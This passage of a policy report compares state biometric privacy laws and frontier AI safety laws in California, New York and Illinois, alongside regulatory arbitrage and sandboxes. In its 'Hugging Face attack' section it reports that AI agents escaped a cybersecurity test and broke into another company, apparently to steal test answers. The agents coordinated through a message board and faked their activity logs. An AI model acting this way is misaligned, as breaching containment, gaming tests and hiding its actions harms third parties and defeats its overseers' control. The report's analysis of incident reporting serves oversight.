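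State judges do not have to follow *Clay*. Illinois appeals courts had not yet ruled on the question when the law firm Thompson Coburn published *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*. Their ruling would prevail over *Clay* because BIPA is a state law.

New BIPA suits fell from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, according to figures from the law firm Duane Morris in TMA News' *Illinois' Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*. The drop has several possible causes. The amendment is the most obvious, because it made each suit worth less, but years of publicity had also given employers reason to hand out consent forms, and lawyers may have been running out of employers to sue. Comparing Illinois with Texas and Washington can't separate these causes, because those two states' biometric laws never allowed such suits.

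### Texas and Washington

Texas first sued under its biometric law in February 2022, about 13 years after the law took effect. It sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over the same photo tagging. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, the largest sum a single state had obtained in a lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to pay Texas $1.4B to end privacy cases* (2025).

Meta paid the equivalent of about $51 per resident in Illinois and $45 per resident in Texas. The Texas attorney general therefore obtained about as much per resident as private lawyers had in Illinois, but Texas acted later and the money went to the state instead of the people in the photos. Texas might never have sued without the Illinois case, and it had an easier job because Illinois users had already won a settlement after years of litigation and Facebook had shut the system down.

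Google agreed in May 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion. The settlement also covers claims about location tracking and private browsing, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025), so it is impossible to tell how much of the money was for the face and voice data claims. A Google spokesman called the claims old and said the company had "long since changed" the policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025). In both Texas cases, the companies say they had ended the disputed practices before they paid. The settlements may still deter other large companies, but a Texas restaurant with a fingerprint clock has much less to fear.

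Washington does not appear to have brought any public case under its 2017 law. The absence of cases is weak evidence against public enforcement, because the law forbids little. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington's New Biometric Privacy Law* (2017) notes that companies may keep biometric data longer than they otherwise could to guard against fraud or legal claims.

### Products withheld from Illinois

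Critics of BIPA say that it deprives Illinois residents of useful technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, claims in *Updates to Illinois Biometric Privacy Law Too Small a Step* (2024) that some companies limit what they offer there or "even pull out of the state entirely". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *New Research Shows IL Privacy Lawsuits on the Rise* (2021) describes Illinois as "stuck in the analog past".

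Sony relaunched Aibo, a robot dog that recognizes its owners' faces, in the United States in 2018 but declined to sell it in Illinois. In the same year, Google blocked people in Illinois and Texas from using a feature that matched their selfies with faces in paintings. In May 2022, Meta turned off some face filters on Facebook and Instagram in the same two states, although it denied that the filters used face recognition. In December 2025, Amazon added a feature to its Ring doorbells that recognizes regular visitors, but did not offer it in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which has its own restrictions on face recognition.

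Three of these four products were also unavailable in Texas, so a private right of action isn't the only reason companies withdraw products. Google blocked its selfie feature there four years before Texas had sued anyone. Washington is not on the list, probably because its law excludes photographs. A law's scope may therefore affect companies' choices as much as who enforces it does. But these are a few well-publicized products, and nobody seems to have counted how many similar features companies offer in all 50 states.

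It is also unclear how much of this is a loss. BIPA permits face scans with written consent, so Google could have asked people to agree before they took a selfie. A doorbell company can't realistically get a signature from everyone who comes to the door, so BIPA comes close to banning that feature. People who want the feature lose a convenience, but mail carriers and other visitors avoid a face scan they never agreed to.

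### What researchers have not measured

The two large studies of BIPA count lawsuits and describe who sues whom. No published study seems to have estimated whether the law made companies ask for consent more often, collect less data or invest less in Illinois.

*Rosenbach* would be a good starting point for such a study because it made lawsuits much more attractive on a known date in 2019 without changing what companies had to do. Researchers could compare the share of employers using fingerprint clocks in Illinois and Indiana before and after the ruling. The clocks' manufacturers might have this data in their sales records, and some would have reason to share it because workers have sued them too. The pandemic made employers everywhere wary of shared fingerprint readers, but difference-in-differences would remove that effect if it was similar in both states.

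Time clocks would be easier to study than apps because each clock is in one place. When Facebook shut down its face recognition system, it removed face scans in Indiana as well as Illinois, so comparing the two states would make BIPA appear to have had no effect.

A fall in the number of fingerprint time clocks would not by itself show whether workers were better off. Researchers would also need to know how many of the remaining clocks came with a consent form, and whether workers who objected could clock in some other way.

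### Private suits compared with enforcement by officials

The main argument for private suits is that they get a law enforced. ACLU of Illinois (2024) calls BIPA the most protective law of its kind and stresses its private right of action. The record mostly supports the argument about enforcement. People in Illinois filed hundreds of suits a year against companies of every size, while Texas brought a few very large cases and Washington apparently brought none. A lawsuit in Illinois also restricted Clearview's business nationwide.

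But people in Illinois had the same right to sue from 2008, and for years they hardly used it. The suits came after a court confirmed that plaintiffs could collect a fixed sum without proving harm. A right to sue only for actual losses would probably have produced far fewer cases, since a worker who scanned a finger without signing a form has usually lost no money.

BIPA violations are also unusually easy to spot, because a worker knows that her employer scans her finger and whether she signed anything. A job applicant in New York City usually doesn't know whether software scored her résumé, so a right to sue would help her less unless employers also had to tell her about the software.

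The main argument against private suits is that the payments have little to do with harm. Payments varied widely in two recent settlements. Workers at the manufacturer Thermoflex who used a finger scanner could claim about $900 each (Aljets, *$9 million settlement ends Thermoflex BIPA class action lawsuit*, 2026), while Illinois residents who did a video interview through the hiring platform HireVue could claim about $150 (Open Class Actions, *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement*, 2026).

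| Settlement | Total | Approximate amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| BNSF | $75 million | $1,600 before fees |
| White Castle | $9.4 million | $990 before fees |
| Thermoflex | $9 million | $900 |
| Facebook | $650 million | $400 |
| HireVue | $3.75 million | $150 |

On this record, the critics are right that payments do not match the harm done. It is hard to see why people should receive four times as much for a fingerprint scanned at a railyard gate as for a face scan that could identify them in other people's photos. The amounts depend more on how many people file claims, how much the company can pay and how its lawyers judge the risk of a trial.

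Enforcement by officials has the same problem. Meta's $1.4 billion payment to Texas was no more closely based on a measured injury, and the people whose faces Meta scanned did not get a check. Fixed sums are also meant to deter companies. A stolen fingerprint, unlike a password, cannot be replaced, so a law that applied only after a thief had used one would come too late to protect the worker. The payment needs to be large enough that companies would rather hand out the form. A single payment of $1,000 per worker seems to be enough, which makes the extra $499,000 in the example hard to defend.

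Critics also object to what lawyers earn. Chamber of Progress found that in eight consumer settlements, law firms received an average of $11.5 million per case and individuals received $506. The comparison is misleading because one firm may represent more than a million people. In the Facebook case, the lawyers received $97.5 million, 15% of the total. Critics have a stronger example in Clearview, where the lead lawyers replaced the original plaintiffs, none of whom had agreed to the settlement. The deal the lawyers negotiated gave victims a financial interest in the growth of the company that had scanned them.

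Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024, covers biometric data and lets individuals sue through the state's consumer protection law. But they must show an injury to their business or property, and the law guarantees no fixed sum. If few people sue over face scans in Washington while suits continue in Illinois, that would suggest that Illinois's guaranteed $1,000 matters more than the right to sue.

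## Safety laws for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois

The laws on frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models, mainly aim to prevent disasters that have not happened yet, whereas face-scanning laws cover something companies do millions of times a day. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked another company. State officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

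### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. According to the local news site Mission Local, the bill would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and maintain a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical".

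Newsom vetoed the bill that September. R Street's *California’s AI Contradiction* quotes his demand that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science". He asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended an approach called "trust but verify", in which developers disclose how they manage risks and the government checks those disclosures. Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines the next month, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

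Late amendments weakened SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists several. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. They also replaced a duty to publish risk assessments for models that developers use internally with a duty to send the state confidential summaries. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

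### What the three laws require

Most of SB 53 applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When the law passed, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The threshold could exclude more models over time if developers learn to train equally capable ones with less computing power.

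| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Main duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously injured | Within 72 hours | Yes |
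| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer chooses its own tests and limits, and SB 53 requires it to follow them, so a developer whose framework promises little has few obligations under it. A developer that changes its framework significantly must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

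SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risks, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

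Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Even for the smallest company covered, a single fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York's RAISE Act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed limits of $10 million and $30 million, but New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it. MultiState (2025) had expected Governor Kathy Hochul to use that power to bring the act closer to SB 53, partly to answer complaints about a patchwork of state rules.

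SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group SB 53 covers. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although New York's labor law protects workers who report serious public dangers.

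SB 53's protection also depends on whom an employee tells. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, OpenAI fired three safety employees in the fall of 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. SB 53 would probably not have protected them either way, because it does not list outside evaluators.

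### SB 53's first year

Most of the companies SB 53 covers already had a safety framework. Anthropic published its first in 2023, OpenAI followed within months, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had one by the end of 2025. Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. SB 53 therefore mainly changed the legal status of these documents. Before 2026 a company that ignored its own framework risked only criticism, but since then it has also risked a fine.

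Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of the frameworks before and after SB 53, and California does not seem to have listed the companies that comply. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the best-known allegation of a violation. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehavior by such a model and that OpenAI had not used them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general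 has not announced a case over this release.

The dispute resembles the one over New York City's hiring law, where each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software. OpenAI wrote the framework, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. Under the Illinois law, an independent auditor will review such questions from 2028. Before a model is released, an auditor could report that a vague promise has two possible readings, though it cannot make the promise precise.

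Incident reports are also hard for outsiders to count. California exempts them from its public records law, according to the guide *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2027, so the public has no official figure for the law's first eleven months.

That is a problem for the main argument for SB 53, which is that the law is meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. If a state receives only a few reports and publishes them as anonymous totals, legislators elsewhere will learn how many incidents there were but little about what went wrong.

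### The Hugging Face attack

In June and July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models on a set of cybersecurity problems. Its agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

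Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August 10 hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if someone is injured or dies as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control over a model, if someone is injured or dies as a result
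- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody seems to have been injured, so the attack did not fit the third description. It comes closer to the fourth. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, in a test OpenAI had designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. Whether the faked logs showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is debatable, but a system in which 700 agents cooperate on an attack and hide their actions seems a reasonable candidate.

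Snow testified about two weeks before that report came out, so the state decided without one of the most relevant facts. A spokesperson for his office later defended the result by saying that SB 53 does not make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, and reports of every phishing email would not be useful. But an office that relies on developers' own accounts of incidents will often have to decide whether an incident meets the definition before it knows what happened.

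The deadline has a similar weakness, because the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. New York's 72-hour limit will produce faster reports of the incidents it covers, but it won't affect those that nobody notices or that fall outside the definition.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and the bill's text supports him. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a serious harm, even if nobody was hurt. It would also have required annual outside audits from 2026, but it's less clear that an audit would have prevented the attack, since it might not have found the flaw the agents exploited. Wiener also had an interest in making this claim, because he was running for Congress on his record at the time.

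#### How the attack became public

The companies, not the state, told the public about the attack. OpenAI published its own account and let METR and Redwood Research investigate. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 through July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards or response had worked.

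Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local. By September 30 OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations that its models had, or might have, affected them, Duball reports.

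GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* concludes that existing rules do not reliably lead companies to report such incidents or anyone to investigate them. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities about the Hugging Face attack, so the event was reported, and perhaps reportable, in Europe but not in California. This suggests that California's definition was a large part of the problem. However, the EU rules do not require an independent investigation, and *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche 2026) criticizes the American state laws for the same omission. The state laws also do not specify what evidence a developer must keep, and an investigator who arrives months later may have nothing to study if there are no logs.

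#### What the attorneys general did

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the attack, and on September 29 he subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations.

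The complaint's caption names California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing while assuring the public that it kept the tests under strict control. SB 53's ban on false statements covers such assurances, but it caps penalties at $1 million and exempts statements made in good faith. The unfair competition law is older and broader, but no judge has yet ruled whether it covers a model's escape from a test.

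States without a frontier law also acted. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI on August 24, five weeks before California served its own (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Fifteen states, including Alabama, had already demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In this case, SB 53 gave California no visible advantage over Alabama. California may have learned more from the confidential summaries of internal risks, since the attack began inside OpenAI, but the state has not disclosed their contents.

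### Free speech and developers' disclosures

No frontier developer seems to have challenged SB 53 in court. The closest case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which took effect on the same day. AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation about the data they used to train a generative AI system that Californians can use. The documentation must include where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material.

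xAI sued in late December 2025, in *X.AI v. Bonta*. It argued that AB 2013 would force it to give away trade secrets without compensation, that its terms were too vague, and that it compelled speech. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to issue a preliminary injunction. He found that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally to show that the law would expose them, and that it had not shown it was likely to win on free speech. He was also unpersuaded that information about training data would be useless to customers. The ruling was only preliminary, so xAI could still win with better evidence.

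The decision is encouraging for states that want factual reports. A list of data sources describes a company's own product, and so does an incident report, which covers what a model did and when. Both are similar to the disclosure about court costs that the Ohio lawyer in *Zauderer* had to make.

Safety frameworks are harder to defend because they contain opinions. A developer has to explain which risks it considers catastrophic and how likely its model is to cause them, and experts disagree about both. Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 suggest that courts may reject such requirements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that California probably could not make social networks report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their products might expose children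 to harmful material. The businesses would have given those assessments to the state rather than the public, so keeping frameworks confidential would not be enough to solve the problem.

California could answer that both of those laws concerned opinions about speech, while SB 53 concerns bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Governments have long required safety analyses from companies that make drugs or run nuclear plants, and few people think of those analyses as political statements. SB 53 also lets each developer write its framework in its own words, which makes the law weaker as regulation but probably easier to defend in court.

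A challenge would be more likely to succeed if a court accepted xAI's argument, made against Colorado's law, that a model is itself expression. The court could then apply strict scrutiny to rules on what a developer must do before releasing a model, even if the disclosure rules survived.

### Which developers support the laws

Anthropic supported SB 53, although it said it would prefer a federal law. It had been more cautious about SB 1047, saying the amended bill would probably do more good than harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it, but the company has since sued over state AI laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota.

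OpenAI changed its position the most. It had also opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company wanted legislators to amend the law to "expand safeguards". OpenAI had already endorsed the Illinois bill. Its request may have been self-interested, since a company facing several investigations gains from asking for rules, and audits cost a rich company relatively little. But stricter duties would do little to protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, because SB 53's main duties don't apply to them.

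Critics who find the laws too weak mostly object that developers evaluate themselves. California Governor Newsom now partly agrees. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued on September 18, 2026, he asked for advice on several ideas from the bill he had vetoed, including a kill switch and regular outside audits. He also asked whether the state should require companies to report loss-of-control incidents, in addition to those they must already report.

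The resulting recommendations go further than SB 1047 did, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It could also order a model shut down in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

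None of this is law. Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September, but neither requires developers to be audited (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). One creates a voluntary system of approved auditors, and the other creates a register of auditors from 2029. Moses adds that California bills normally take effect the January after they pass, unless two thirds of legislators agree to move faster. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide how much of the plan to support.

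Other critics consider the rules too costly or think states should not write them. R Street, a think tank that favors limited regulation, argues that Newsom has imposed AI mandates since the veto without the evidence he once demanded. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret signing the letter against SB 1047. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that he blames for the OpenAI attack.

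The argument about cost is weak against SB 53 itself, because the companies it covers are rich and most had already written a framework. The argument is stronger against the November recommendations, because testing at every stage could delay a model by weeks and a standard written in 2027 could be out of date by 2028. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the delay or of the harm the testing might prevent.

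### Why outcomes are hard to study

The frontier laws are a poor natural experiment for testing whether they prevent disasters. Only a few companies meet the thresholds, and each generally offers the same models throughout the country. If California's law makes a model safer, people in Nevada benefit as much as people in California, so Nevada can't serve as a control group. SB 53 also stops California's cities from adding their own rules for frontier models, so researchers can't compare cities within the state either.

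A simple comparison of the years before and after SB 53 would be misleading. Reports of escaped agents rose from almost none in 2025 to dozens in 2026, after the law took effect, most likely because models became more capable and because companies and outsiders began looking for such incidents. An effective reporting law would also increase the count.

Catastrophes are too rare to count at all. Suppose that without a law, one would happen on average every 20 years, and that a law cuts the risk in half. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is then

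without the law: e^(−10/20) ≈ 0.61

with the law: e^(−10/40) ≈ 0.78

A quiet decade would be only about 1.3 times as likely with an excellent law as with none, so it would give someone who doubted the law in 2026 little reason to change their mind by 2036.

### What researchers can compare

Disclosure is a more promising subject to study than safety. SB 53 requires a safety report by the day a new frontier model is released. In 2025 developers sometimes published later than that. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety documentation, and xAI did the same with Grok 4. Researchers could count how often covered developers published on time before and after January 2026, and use developers below the revenue threshold as the comparison group.

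Even this study would be small. Suppose each group releases 20 models a year. The covered companies publish on time for 60% of them in 2025 and 90% in 2026, while the other companies go from 30% to 40%. Difference-in-differences gives 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. The standard error is

√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 20] ≈ 0.20

or also about 20 points, so chance alone could easily produce the result. Researchers would do better to read the documents closely. They could check, for instance, whether a company began to describe the risks of internal use in 2026, or replaced firm commitments with vaguer ones once breaking them could lead to a fine.

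European rules complicate this comparison. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety part of a code of practice that also requires a framework. A change in their frameworks could therefore be due to either EU or California law. Meta refused to sign the code, so a change in its framework around January 2026 would be easier to attribute to California's law, but Meta is only one company.

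Another test is whether developers train more models just below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations than just above it, which would suggest they are trying to avoid the law. The threshold counts later fine-tuning, so they would have to allow for that compute from the start. But outsiders can usually only estimate a model's training compute, and an error of 20% could put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

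The Illinois audits may provide the most useful evidence. From 2028, independent auditors will review companies that have been describing their own safety practices for years. Researchers could compare the auditors' findings with the companies' earlier statements without needing a state without audits for comparison. Estimating the effect of the audits themselves would be harder. Duball reports that OpenAI and other developers have also committed to independent auditing under a nonbinding agreement with the White House. If they do so before 2028, the Illinois requirement will appear to change very little.

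## Whether companies move, withdraw or follow the strictest state

Opponents of California's frontier AI bills warned that strict rules would drive companies out of the state. In August 2024 OpenAI told Senator Scott Wiener that SB 1047 could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave. Wiener answered that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving, because it covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. SB 1047 never became law, and no frontier developer seems to have left California because of its successor, SB 53.

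Jurisdictional arbitrage means moving a company, product or activity to the place with the rules the company prefers. Some companies do this, while others stay and obey. A company that dislikes a state's law has four main options:

- relocate the company, as Tesla did on paper in 2024, when it moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package
- move the regulated activity, as Uber did with its self-driving test cars in 2016
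- withdraw the product from that state, as Sony did by not selling its robot dog in Illinois
- follow the strict rule everywhere, as Facebook did in effect when it shut down face recognition worldwide

A company can also make a separate version for the strict state, as xAI did with Grok in Minnesota.

### What decides the response

Moving lets a company escape a state's law only if the law depends on where the company is. Corporate law does, so Tesla could change the rules for its shareholders without moving a factory. Most AI laws depend on where the users are. The social network X moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas in 2024, but it still had to challenge California's AB 2655 in court because the law covered platforms with a million users in the state. The AI law in Texas, which advertises its light regulation, also depends on where users are. The Texas Legislature's *H.B.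 No. 149*, as first introduced, covered anyone who makes "a product or service consumed by residents of this state", and the final law has a similar clause.

If moving doesn't help, the choice depends on the size of the state's market and the cost of running two versions. Suppose an app makes $10 million a year in profit, spread evenly across the US population. California has about 12% of the population and Colorado about 2%, so the app makes about $1.2 million in California and $200,000 in Colorado. Now suppose one of these states passes a rule that would cost $500,000 a year to apply to every American user. The table shows the company's cheapest response, depending on the annual cost of a separate version for that state.

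| | Separate version costs $300,000 | Separate version costs $800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| California passes the rule | Make a separate version | Apply the rule everywhere |
| Colorado passes the rule | Withdraw | Withdraw |

The same rule can therefore protect the whole country if California passes it and deprive people of a product if Colorado does. For software, how far a rule spreads depends largely on what it covers. A company can cheaply switch off a feature for users in one state. Grok's extra limits, for example, applied only in Minnesota. Training a second frontier model would be extremely expensive, so rules on how developers train models should spread further than rules on what an app shows its users.

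### The California effect and the race to the bottom

The California effect is the idea that a large, strict state can raise standards elsewhere. Vogel (1995), in *Trading up*, a book on consumer and environmental rules, named it after California's limits on car exhaust. Carmakers needed California's drivers as customers, so they designed cleaner cars. Once they had paid for the design, they had less reason to oppose the same limits in other places, and other states and eventually Congress adopted them.

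Carmakers never have to meet more than two sets of exhaust standards, because federal law lets other states choose only between California's and the federal ones. But an AI company could face fifty sets of rules, and sometimes none of them is the strictest. If two states require different wording for the label on a deepfake, for example, a campaign cannot satisfy both by choosing the tougher label.

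The opposing idea is the race to the bottom, in which states weaken their rules to attract companies or keep them from leaving. The law professor Peter Swire prefers the terms "Race to Strictness" and "Race to Laxity", because whether states loosen their rules is a separate question from whether doing so is bad. Some scholars have argued that looser rules are more efficient.

Researchers disagree about how common such races are. Swire wrote that most scholars of environmental and corporate law expected a race to laxity. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a collection of essays that grew out of Vogel's book, reports that nearly everyone who has studied the race to the bottom disputes it. The two claims are partly about different things, since Swire was writing about competition between American states and the essays are about countries in a global economy. A company can move from California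 to Texas much more easily than from the United States to France, so such races may be more common among states than the findings on countries suggest.

AI laws have become stricter in some states and looser in others. New York and Illinois followed California in regulating frontier developers, while Colorado dropped its duty of care after critics warned that businesses would leave. Colorado's change resembles a race to laxity, though no company had to move for it to happen. Legislators can change a law in response to a company's threat to leave even if the company would never carry it out, and they have little way of checking whether it would.

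### Uber's move to Arizona

In mid-December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California required. It argued that the rule covered only cars that can drive without anyone monitoring them. Uber's cars had safety drivers, and the company compared them to Teslas on Autopilot, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars on December 21, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration* (2016).

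The next day Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where they needed only an ordinary registration (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had allowed self-driving tests by executive order in 2015. That week he was promoting his state on social media as an alternative to California (Galvan, 2016, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*).

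The DMV said it could issue the permit in less than 72 hours, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). But permit holders had to file public reports on crashes and on how often safety drivers took control, and Uber could avoid that reporting in Arizona. In March 2017 Uber got California permits for two cars and resumed testing in San Francisco, while continuing its much larger program in Arizona.

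On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates crashes, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The board mainly blamed the driver's inattention and Uber's poor safety practices, but also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor.

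That finding is the best evidence against Arizona's rules, but it doesn't show that California's rules would have saved Herzberg. Uber had a California permit when she died, and California did not test a company's software before granting one, so the same system, with the same kind of safety driver, could have been on the road in San Francisco. California's reporting rules might have alerted officials to problems with Uber's cars, but Uber drove too little there to produce much data.

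One death is too little evidence to compare two states' rules. US traffic kills a little more than one person per 100 million miles, and Uber's test cars had driven roughly 3 million miles by the time of the crash. Ordinary traffic would cause about 0.03 deaths over that distance, so the crash was a reason to doubt that Uber's cars were as safe as human drivers. But Uber's test cars drove far more in Arizona than in California, which made a fatal crash more likely there whatever the rules.

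#### The two states since then

Arizona still has lighter rules than California. A company that wants to run cars without a driver in Arizona mainly has to certify to the state that the cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. California requires separate DMV permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering a commercial service, and its Public Utilities Commission must also approve paid rides.

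Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, almost three years before California let it charge for such rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Arizona's lighter rules probably helped, although Phoenix also has wide streets and dry weather. But by late 2025, Waymo had far more cars in California than in Arizona. The rules seem to have affected where the service started more than where it grew, since a taxi company eventually has to operate where there are enough passengers.

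A strict state's decision can also affect a service in other states. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, so Arizona would have been a poor comparison for measuring the effect of California's decision.

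### Utah's and Texas's sandboxes

Utah and Texas try to attract AI companies through regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can test a product while the state relaxes a rule that hinders it. Utah's agreements specify which rule changes, how many people may use the product, and what the company must report, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*. A test can last up to 12 months, and the state can extend it twice by the same period. The agency that regulates the field must also approve the test.

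At least seven companies had joined by October 2026, all with products related to health:

| Company | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| ElizaChat | Gives students mental health support |
| Dentacor | Helps diagnose dental conditions from X-rays |
| Doctronic | Renews prescriptions for common drugs |
| Legion Health | Renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs |
| August AI | Renews prescriptions |
| Nolla Health | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams |
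| Expect Fitness | Assesses patients and plans pelvic floor therapy |

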